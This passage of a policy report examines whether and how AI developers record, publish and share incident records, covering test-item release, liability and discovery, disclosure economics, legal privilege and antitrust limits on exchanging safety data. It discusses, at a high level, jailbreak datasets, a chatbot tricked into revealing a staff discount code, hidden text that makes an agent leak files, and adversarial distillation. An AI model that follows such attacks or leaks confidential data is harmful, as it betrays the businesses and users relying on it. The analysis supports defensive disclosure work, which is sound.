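This compromise does not let outsiders check the answers. SecureBio has noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagree with its virology answer key, and the key could be wrong on some of them. Specialists averaged only 22.1%, so an outsider might reasonably want to check it. SecureBio could show the key to a few independent virologists, or publish harmless questions after retiring them.

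Open attack data has also helped defenders. Piet and colleagues built their dataset from public collections of jailbreaks and ordinary conversations, then published it so others could test detectors on it. They argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because the jailbreaks were already public. That argument is much weaker for a new attack on a model in use.

### Which parts of a record to release

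A holder can often release part of a record and withhold the rest. The table uses invented figures for the earlier example of the shop chatbot and its staff discount code.

| Part of the record | Example | Who benefits | Main risk of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate result | 12 of 200 attempts revealed the code | Customers and insurers comparing systems | Low, but it points attackers to weak systems |
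| Category | Leak of confidential business information | Other companies deciding what to test | Low, unless it comes with a success rate for an unfixed flaw |
| Root cause | The shop put the code in the chatbot's instructions, though the chatbot never needed it | Companies that may have made the same mistake | Moderate, because it may reveal how to attack similar systems |
| Raw items | The 12 messages and the chatbot's replies | Researchers and developers reproducing the failure | High for working jailbreaks and hazardous answers; contamination for test questions |

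Combining results makes them safer to publish but less informative. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents an index that reduces a model's results on several biological tests to one number. The number shows whether models are improving overall without revealing the test questions. But a model that is good at laboratory troubleshooting could get the same number as one that is good at designing proteins, and a government might want to respond to them differently.

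Root causes are the hardest part of a record to judge. Telling other shops that the chatbot had access to a code it did not need helps them and gives an attacker very little. But an equally short explanation of why a safeguard against weapons questions failed could be enough for an expert to rebuild the attack. The record's holder could tell other developers the cause immediately and publish it only after those developers have checked their own models.

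Holders can sometimes publish raw attacks that no longer work on the most capable models. The 95 attacks that the Gray Swan organisers released no longer worked on those models, but anyone still running the Qwen model remained exposed to them.

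## What does a company risk by recording and disclosing its own incidents?

A record that is useless to attackers can still hurt the company it describes. Investors might sell their shares when they learn of an incident, and an injured customer might use the record as evidence in court. The legal danger starts when an employee writes the record, even if the company never shares it.

### McGregor's argument

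Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, expecting companies and governments to add their own records, but they have added fewer than he hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he argues that companies hold back because of liability. A plaintiff must establish a harm to sue for damages, and an incident record describes one. A detailed, honest explanation of what went wrong is the most useful kind of record for both engineers and a plaintiff's lawyers, so the companies that best understand their failures have good reason not to write about them.

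McGregor adds that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which don't use the words "harm" and "incident". The label gives little legal protection because a plaintiff can demand a bug report too. The label can also make the record less useful to others. A bug report describes what engineers need to fix, but it may leave out who lost money and how much, which an insurer would need to know.

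### Discovery and product liability

Plaintiffs obtain a company's records through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence the other requests. If a passenger sued an airline over its chatbot, her lawyers could ask for the log of her conversation, similar complaints from other passengers and engineers' messages about the fault. The airline could object that a request was excessive or covered confidential legal advice, but not that the documents were embarrassing. It would also have to keep the documents once it expected a lawsuit.

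Product liability makes companies pay for harm that their defective products cause. The defect can be a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or a missing warning. A plaintiff can also sue for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Internal records matter most when the dispute is about what the company knew. A log of 40 earlier complaints suggests that the company could have foreseen the next one, and a jury that sees it may also award punitive damages, which are added to the plaintiff's compensation to punish the defendant.

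Social media companies avoided most such lawsuits for decades because of Section 230, a US law from 1996 that protects them from liability for what their users post. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that legal experts do not think the law covers AI, because models create their own content. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court will presume that its product is defective.

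### The verdict against Meta and Google

McGregor's main example is a March 2026 verdict, which news reports confirm. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube (owned by Google) responsible for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), half of the $6 million award was punitive damages and Meta's share was 70%. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. The jury saw internal Meta documents, including a memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram requires users to be at least 13.

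McGregor presents the case as part of the spread of product liability, but ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence. The verdict is not final, because Meta appealed in July after the judge refused a new trial in June, and YouTube planned to appeal too. Other juries do not have to follow the verdict, though it may affect how much companies pay to settle.

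The sums can be far larger than $6 million. Olson puts Meta's recent penalties and settlements at $42 billion, although legal experts expect an appeal to reduce the largest, a $25 billion penalty over privacy. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* warns company lawyers that every internal debate about features designed to hold users' attention could now be used as evidence that a product's design is defective. It predicts that the same reasoning will extend to AI products.

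Some of the memos in the Los Angeles trial were about winning young users, so they were quite unlike incident records. Internal research also hurt Meta, partly because it seemed to contradict the company's public statements. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified, made that point in a March 2026 CNBC article that Currier quotes on a copyright blog. A company that had already published its findings would have less to fear from such contradictions.

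OpenAI now faces a dispute over its own records. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims, their families and the provincial government sued the company. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegations that an OpenAI team reviewed the alleged shooter's flagged ChatGPT conversations in June 2025, found a credible threat of gun violence and recommended alerting the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled it. OpenAI says it did not know about a second account until after the shooting. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in December a California judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations.

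If the allegations are true, OpenAI's own assessment may be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Keeping no records avoids creating such evidence but adds a different legal risk. If OpenAI had never reviewed the conversations, it would have had no chance to warn anyone, and the plaintiffs could have argued that a careful company would have looked.

### When silence looks like bad news

Companies also have to consider how customers will react to what they publish. Two early economic theory papers, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), argued that buyers treat silence as bad news, so nearly every seller ends up disclosing, including most with bad records.

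Suppose five companies sell chatbots and each keeps an incident record. Customers who saw the records would pay $100,000, $80,000, $60,000, $40,000 and $20,000 for the five products. They know that every company has a record, and they can check that a published one is true. If all five companies stay silent, customers offer each the average, $60,000, so the best two companies publish. Customers then offer the other three $40,000, the average for that group, so the $60,000 company publishes too. The offer to the remaining two falls to $30,000, and the $40,000 company publishes. Even if the last company stays silent, customers can tell that it is the worst.

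Grossman also considered warranties, which help when buyers cannot check a seller's claims before they buy. A developer that was confident in its chatbot could promise to cover customers' losses. OpenAI's standard terms instead cap its liability at twelve months' payments. A developer might set such a cap even if it expected few failures, because customers decide how to use the product and might be less careful if the developer covered all their losses.

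Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) changed one assumption. In his model, outsiders do not know whether a company has any information to disclose. Add five more chatbot companies to the example, with the same range of quality but no records, and suppose customers cannot tell which companies keep records. The five new companies have nothing to publish and are worth $60,000 on average. If the two worst record-keepers also stay silent, the average value of the seven silent companies, in thousands of dollars, is:

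(5 × 60 + 40 + 20) / 7 ≈ 51

The three better record-keepers still publish, because each can get at least $60,000 by doing so. The two worst now get $51,000 by staying silent, which is more than they would get by publishing. This version fits AI better than the original because the industry has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a silent company is hiding a record or never made one.

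### When a company gains by not keeping records

Dye's model alone gives a company no reason to avoid keeping records. In the example, a company that keeps no record gets $51,000. A company that keeps a private record can publish it if it is good and hide it if it is bad, so before it knows what the record will contain, it can expect about $69,000.

Discovery changes this calculation because a lawsuit can expose a hidden record. Two of the five possible records are bad enough to hide, so the chance of having one is 40%. If a lawsuit would expose a hidden record one time in ten, the overall chance of exposure is 4%. Keeping a record was worth about $17,000, so a company would do better without one if exposure cost it more than roughly $430,000.

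If customers can see that a company keeps records, perhaps because it has announced an incident programme, they again take its silence as bad news. The company therefore gets whatever its record is worth, which is $60,000 on average. A company that openly keeps no records also gets $60,000, so keeping them earns nothing extra on average, and it costs money and adds legal risk.

Meta may have reasoned in a similar way. According to the CNBC article, the company began clamping down on its research teams after Frances Haugen, a Facebook researcher, became a whistleblower.

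The example leaves out the main reason to keep records, which is that they help a company fix its product. An airline that learns from 40 complaints may prevent the one that would have led to a lawsuit. It also ignores how much customers dislike uncertainty. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, adjust the value of an AI investment for risk:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation

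Here the standard deviation measures how much the return could vary, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes that variation. If a chatbot has an expected return of $100,000 and a standard deviation of $60,000, and λ is 0.5, the buyer values it at $70,000. If incident records helped the buyer avoid the riskiest uses and cut the standard deviation to $20,000, the value would rise to $90,000. A company with an ordinary record might therefore gain by publishing it, if customers understood the record and didn't assume that competitors who published nothing were safer.

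### How share prices respond to data breaches

The closest evidence on the cost of disclosure comes from studies of data breaches. Researchers compare the change in a company's share price after an announcement with the change they would expect from the wider market. If the market's movement implies a fall of 1% and the share price falls by 3%, they attribute the other 2 percentage points to the announcement.

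*The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2003) studied 43 breaches at 38 companies between 1995 and 2000. Shares fell by about 5.5% when the breach exposed confidential information, but other breaches had no significant effect. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches and found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days, or $1.65 billion per breach. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a smaller drop across 79 breaches, about 0.6% around the announcement, which lost statistical significance within days.

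These studies cannot show what a company would have saved by staying silent, because investors learned of the breach and its disclosure together. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) comes closer by comparing attacks companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and about 3.6% in the month a withheld one came to light. The larger fall may reflect investors punishing concealment, but the researchers think companies mainly withheld the more serious attacks. They estimate that companies disclosed an attack once investors already thought it about 40% likely. This fits Dye's model, in which companies hide bad news when outsiders are unsure whether there is any.

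The results apply best to AI incidents that expose private data, such as an agent that leaks a customer's files. A chatbot that misquotes a fare is unlikely to move an airline's share price. A near miss may give investors no damage to price, only evidence that something worse could happen. Many AI developers also have no publicly traded shares, so any reaction would have to come from customers and lenders.

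### Customers' secrets and regulators' files

An incident record, such as the log of a failed conversation, may include a user's medical history or a business customer's plans, which a contract or privacy law may forbid the developer to share. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Whether or not the lawsuit succeeds, it gives developers a reason to be careful about sharing conversations, even for safety work. Removing names helps, but an unusual story can still identify the person who told it.

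A regulator that receives a voluntary report may use it to start an investigation or support a penalty. Private plaintiffs may benefit too, because most US federal appeals courts that have considered the question hold that a company that gives privileged documents to a government agency loses the privilege against everyone else. A regulator's promise not to punish the company would therefore still leave it open to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 restricted regulators' use of shared information, but only for cyber threats.

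McGregor thinks governments should begin by collecting AI security incidents. Officials have long experience with security data, and collecting it is politically easier than collecting data that could increase powerful companies' liabilities. He sees H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, as a way to start with voluntary measures on security and extend the work to other kinds of safety data. Starting with security would leave out cases like Air Canada's, in which nobody attacked the system.

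### Sending records through lawyers

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have in-house lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. For example, an airline's lawyers might read 40 complaints about bereavement fares and then instruct the engineers to make the chatbot link to the official fares page.

Companies that want to keep incident records out of court rely partly on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide a chatbot log by emailing it to a lawyer. A lawyer's involvement may also fail to protect an investigation that the company would have carried out anyway. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had overseen the work, because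 the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report without any lawsuit.

A company can also lose the privilege if its lawyers interfere with the findings. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge ruled that the privilege did not protect four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. According to the court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" work about harm to teenagers while Meta was already facing related lawsuits. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client seeks advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause, which is much less than finding that Meta committed fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according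 to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

The limits of the exception remain uncertain. In January 2026, a California federal judge ruled that it did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals let the Washington order stand because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Case Updates*). That test is demanding, so the decision does not mean the court agreed with the reasoning behind the order. The Chamber, a business group, had filed a brief against the order.

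Even lawful use of privilege can make a company learn less. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others who deal with cyberattacks. It found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements and strictly limit who can see the investigators' reports. Sharing the analysis with another developer could also end the privilege. McGregor's arrangement might therefore help a company fix its own chatbot, but it would do little to help other companies avoid the same mistake.

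### A legal privilege for safety analysis

A legislature could protect safety records directly. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send accounts and analyses of medical errors to approved patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across hospitals. Courts generally cannot order the release of this material or admit it as evidence, with a narrow exception for criminal cases. The Act does not protect medical records, bills or other documents that exist separately from the reporting system.

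In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department reported that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with such an organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. This suggests hospitals will take part when the law protects them, but their satisfaction doesn't prove that patients suffered fewer injuries.

Critics object that privilege keeps evidence from injured people. Supporters reply that the law can protect the analysis of an incident while leaving the facts available, as in medicine, where a patient can still get the medical record and ask another doctor to explain it. The table shows the same split for an airline chatbot that misquotes fares.

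| Part of the record | Could an injured customer get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the model version | Yes | These are facts about the event |
| Other customers' complaints | Yes, without private details | The airline would receive them anyway |
| Engineers' analysis for a safety organisation | No | They might not write it without protection |
| A manager's decision to keep the chatbot running after a warning | It should be available | It shows what the airline knew and chose to do |

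The last row is the hardest to settle. A conversation log shows that the chatbot gave bad advice, but a plaintiff seeking punitive damages also has to show that the company knew of the danger. If a company could put its warnings inside a privileged analysis, the facts still available to the plaintiff would not be enough to prove that knowledge. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, for example, rely heavily on allegations about what OpenAI's staff recommended and who overruled them.

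Courts have to decide which records a privilege covers. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 did not protect incident reports that state law required the hospital to keep. A privilege for AI could follow the same rule, protecting a company's extra analysis but not its mandatory reports or operating decisions.

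A privilege law for AI incidents should also require developers to preserve the logs and the relevant model version, and to let plaintiffs' experts test that version. These safeguards matter more for AI than for medicine. A doctor can often judge another doctor's work from the patient's chart, but an expert may be unable to explain a chatbot's failure without testing the model, which the developer may have retired. With those requirements, a narrow privilege seems better than leaving each company to route its records through lawyers, because other companies could learn from the analysis and injured people would still have a workable case.

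### Anonymous reports

Removing the company's name from a report is simpler than changing the law. This works best for common failures, such as a chatbot misquoting prices, which could have happened at any of hundreds of businesses. It works poorly for frontier developers because they have few competitors. If only three companies sell a certain kind of agent, a reader has a one-in-three chance of guessing which one failed, and a news story could reveal which it was.

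Complete anonymity also makes reports harder to trust. The collector can't ask what happened next, check whether two reports describe the same event or rule out that a competitor made the report up. The OECD framework makes the submitter's identity a mandatory field. A collector could also take the submitter's name, ask its questions and then delete the name, as US aviation's voluntary scheme does. But until it did, a court could order it to reveal the name unless the law protected its files.

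## Does antitrust law stop rival companies from exchanging safety data?

Giving a competitor even a harmless, anonymous record can cause legal trouble. To keep companies competing, antitrust law restricts what rivals may agree on and sometimes what they may tell each other. Developers often cite it as a reason for not exchanging safety data.

### What the law forbids

US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal per se, which means illegal whatever their purpose or effect. If two bakeries agree on the price of a loaf, they cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. The same rule applies to rivals who divide up customers or agree to produce less.

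Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Two bakeries that warn each other about an oven that catches fire would almost certainly pass this test.

Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, so their legality depends partly on what companies share. A jailbreak reveals little about a developer's prices or plans. The results of a dangerous-capability evaluation on an unreleased model could reveal how capable the model is and when it will launch. A rival that learns the launch has been delayed by three months has less reason to hurry its own release or keep its prices down. Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by leaving out launch dates, customers and costs.

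A good motive does not make an agreement that harms competition legal. An engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). AI developers could argue that sharing jailbreaks leads to better products, which is a benefit to competition, but not that safety justifies competing less.

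Private plaintiffs, such as a company's subscribers, can collect three times their losses if they win an antitrust case. In-house lawyers take some of the blame if they approve an exchange that leads to such a defeat, but they are unlikely to be blamed if they refuse one and another developer never hears about a flaw. They may therefore forbid exchanges that a court would allow.

### The withdrawn guidelines

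In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, argues that the withdrawal made companies less certain what they could do, although the guidelines had never dealt with AI.

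The withdrawal of the guidelines did not change the law, and it probably hurt frontier developers less than smaller companies. The guidelines had offered a "safety zone" to most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers would have exceeded that limit, but a group of start-ups might not have.

The agencies have asked for public comments on new guidelines. RAND and several other organisations urged them to cover AI security.

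### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented case of antitrust worries in AI concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often legitimately distill their own models. Distillation is "adversarial" when an outsider breaks a developer's terms of service to copy its model, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. A record of such an attempt is a kind of incident record.

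Developers have good reason to pool these records. If someone trying to copy their models spreads questions across three developers and hundreds of accounts, each developer sees only some of the activity, which may look like ordinary use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, suggests sharing account details, traffic sources, usage patterns and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two developers can check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other.

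Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Two months later, according to Just Security, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

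The two accounts are compatible, because the April report described detection and Meserole said that only the discussion of countermeasures had yet to begin. The headline's "Unite to Combat" overstated the facts in the report.

Antitrust law gives some reason to treat detection and countermeasures differently. If one developer tells another that a group of accounts looks suspicious, each can still decide whether to block them, but an agreement to block them looks more like a boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with a customer. A court might well accept a boycott of people who break the terms of service, but a cautious lawyer would want confirmation before the developers made such an agreement.

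Meserole runs a body funded by companies that would benefit from looser rules, so his account is not neutral. It is still fairly persuasive, because distillation by outsiders hurts all the Forum's members. They therefore have less reason to withhold distillation records from each other than to withhold jailbreaks or test results, so rivalry is a weaker explanation for their failure to share those records.

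The written *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear antitrust guidance but does not call for an exemption. It also raises two other legal uncertainties that new antitrust guidance would not settle: whether export controls restrict what companies can share, and whether the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies raised the same worry about sharing data on cyberattacks. In 2000 the Justice Department told a research body for the electricity industry that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange cybersecurity information. Many companies' lawyers still advised against such exchanges. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that technical data about threats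 differs from information about prices or business plans, and that sharing it is unlikely to harm competition.

The statement described how two federal agencies would act, but it did not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. For companies that follow its rules, the Act:

- exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law
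- protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself
- preserves any legal privilege that covers the information
- keeps the information out of reach of public-records requests
- limits regulators' use of it against the company

Companies that share must do so for a cybersecurity purpose and remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act dealt with several of the fears that make companies keep incident records to themselves.

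It is uncertain how far the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act covers AI. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, thinks the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need. He still recommends adding terms such as "distillation attacks", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

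### What happened when the protection lapsed

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and then failed to renew it on time. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives the dates.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| Mid-November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
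| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| February to September 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third extension |

Congress had not agreed on a longer renewal by early December. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. The main opponent is Senator Rand Paul, whose objection is unrelated to antitrust. He wants any long renewal to limit federal officials' contacts with social media companies.

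The Act's lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service warned that private exchanges of threat information might collapse without the Act. Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it.

This is weak evidence that companies can do without protection, because the longer lapse lasted only six weeks and companies may have expected Congress to restore the Act. But Daniel's distinction between old and new exchanges is plausible. Companies that have traded data for years know their partners and have already persuaded their lawyers to allow it. AI developers are still setting up their exchanges, so legal uncertainty probably holds them back more.

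### The 2026 bill: sharing

In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, one from each party in both chambers, introduced a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* has one clause on sharing information and another on jointly delaying AI. Both apply only to listed risks, which are, in short:

1. theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by entities they own, control or direct, in a way that significantly threatens national security
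2. substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or offensive cyber weapons
3. serious disruption of critical infrastructure
4. a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
5. AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of these dangers
6. weaknesses that let intruders into an AI system, if they create one of these dangers or serve one of the four governments

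The sharing clause would let companies exchange information or assistance about these risks if they act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. A free exchange fits that condition better than a sale, because a developer that charges for its jailbreaks also wants to make money.

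A company that receives information would have to use it for security and maintain reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, a developer could use a rival's evaluation results to test its own safeguards, but would need to keep those results from the team that plans its product launches. The clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information.

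Under the sharing clause, developers could warn each other about a user they suspect of distilling their models, but because of the ban on boycotts, the clause might not protect an agreement to cut that user off.

The table shows how the 2015 Act and the bill's sharing clause would apply to five kinds of record. No court has ruled on these examples, so the answers are based only on a plain reading of the two texts.

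| Record | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that makes an AI agent leak a user's files | Probably covered, as a way to defeat a security control | Covered only if it creates a listed risk |
| Signs that someone is copying a model | Unclear | Covered if one of the four governments is behind it, or if the copy would create another listed risk |
| A jailbreak that gets help with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered |
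| The result of a biological weapons evaluation | Not covered | Covered |
| A chatbot's wrong answer about fares | Not covered | Not covered |

The second row is less certain than the bill's supporters suggest. A private Chinese company would fall under the first risk on the list only if a listed government owned, controlled or directed it. Developers that could not show this would have to rely on another risk, for example by arguing that the copied model might help someone build a weapon.

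The bill's exemption is an affirmative defence, so someone could still sue a company that relied on it, and the company would have to show that it had probably met the conditions. This discourages abuse, but it also gives companies less certainty, since they might spend years in court before learning whether an exchange was lawful.

The bill is also narrower than the 2015 Act because it protects companies only from antitrust claims. It does not preserve legal privilege or shield shared records from a plaintiff's lawyers, so a developer that feared a product liability lawsuit would have as much reason to withhold an incident record as before.

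### The 2026 bill: coordinated delay

The second clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI to reduce a listed risk. Suppose three developers have finished similar models and worry that outsiders will copy them. One developer would gain little by restricting its model to trusted customers for 60 days, because outsiders could copy either of the other two. All three would have to agree to the restriction, and a court might see that as an agreement to produce less, which can be illegal per se.

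Before they started, the companies would have to give the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned limits, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not know why a product was late.

The Attorney General could ask a court to block any sharing or joint delay that violated antitrust law. The exemption would protect the companies only if they proved that they met its conditions. Even then, the court could stop them if the Attorney General showed that their actions were likely to increase the listed risks overall. A joint delay might increase them by giving a less careful developer time to catch up.

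### Arguments over an exemption

Supporters of reform say that current law is too slow and uncertain for AI. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for government action for years, and that employees of leading developers privately blame antitrust advice for the lack of cooperation. A company can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan, but the answer often takes months, and by then a jailbreak may have stopped working. A federal law reduces the antitrust risk of joint research, but it generally requires a formal arrangement, and engineers who find a shared flaw may want to call a competitor the same day.

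The Just Security article comes from people with a stake in the bill. They developed a proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill. Their account of what employees say in private is also impossible to check.

Many antitrust experts prefer guidance to an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, thought that the rule of reason, helped by faster answers from the agencies, could handle genuine cooperation. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduce competition. Another said that developers have already shown they lack the right incentives and that the government should regulate them directly. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

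Carmakers' cooperation on pollution controls shows how such abuse can happen. In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to share their patents on these controls for free. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest of using their cooperation to avoid competing on this equipment and to delay installing it. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The American bill could not protect AI developers from European competition law.

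These objections apply mainly to coordinated delay. The Chamber asked its experts about companies that slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about companies that only exchange jailbreaks or incident records. Both carmaking cases involved agreements to hold technology back. The carmakers' patent sharing is still a warning, because a company that must give every improvement to its rivals has less reason to make improvements.

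The sharing clause would be easier to defend as a separate bill. It covers conduct that is mostly legal already, so it would mainly reassure lawyers, whereas the delay clause could legalise agreements that courts now forbid. Guidance like the 2014 statement would be quicker than legislation and might be enough for most exchanges of jailbreaks, though private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

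The federal government currently seems unlikely to bring such a case. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But a later administration could take a different view, and private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring an antitrust lawsuit.

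### How much of the shortage antitrust explains

Antitrust law does not ban the exchange of safety data. The Frontier Model Forum's six members share vulnerabilities, threats and information about worrying capabilities under present law. Legal caution seems to limit what they discuss and slow them down, and it probably affects joint responses more than data sharing. Smaller developers outside the Forum may find it harder to pay for legal advice.

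Much of the missing trade would be between companies that do not compete. A red-team firm that sells jailbreaks to a developer, or an airline that gives complaint records to its insurer, has little to fear from antitrust law. The information paradox and the fear of lawsuits better explain why such deals are still rare. A developer could also avoid most of the antitrust risk by independently publishing its safety findings. If antitrust were the main obstacle, developers would presumably publish far more of the findings that do not help attackers.

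Companies may also stay silent because they fear losing their lead to rivals, and they can use their lawyers' advice as an excuse. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, gave a Senate committee a similar warning, saying that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. Legal advice is usually confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell an excuse from a real concern.

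Experience with the 2015 Act suggests that an antitrust exemption would increase sharing only to a limited extent. The Act supports a free federal programme through which companies and agencies can automatically send each other signs of cyberattacks. Participating companies are protected from antitrust claims and several other kinds of liability, yet according to the Congressional Research Service, government agencies still supply most of what the programme distributes.

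## What have industry clearinghouses achieved?

A clearinghouse collects records from many parties and passes them on under agreed rules. A government can run one, such as the federal programme that shares signs of cyberattacks, or companies can set up their own. The leading AI developers have had one since March 2025. Other industries have used clearinghouses for decades, so there is some evidence about what makes them work.

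### How a clearinghouse works

Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak that gets its model to help with cyberattacks, and it wants to warn other developers. A typical clearinghouse would handle the warning like this:

1. The developer submits the jailbreak on a standard form, with the date, the affected models and the success rate.
2. Staff check that the record is complete and new, and they or another member test whether the jailbreak works.
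3. Staff remove the developer's name and any details about its users.
4. The clearinghouse sends the record to the members entitled to see it, perhaps with a severity rating.
5. Those members use the record only for the purposes in their agreement, such as fixing their own safeguards.

With a clearinghouse, each developer signs one agreement. If developers exchanged records in pairs instead, six developers would need 15 agreements and 20 would need 190.

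Clearinghouse members usually pay a fee or contribute records of their own, so they don't have to agree on a price for a jailbreak they haven't seen, which avoids the information paradox. A standard form saves members from relabelling each other's data, and lawyers can settle in advance what antitrust law allows.

A member can still free ride by reading everything and contributing nothing. A clearinghouse also does little to protect members from lawsuits. Plaintiffs can still demand the original record from the company, and they can also seek the clearinghouse's copy.

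### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

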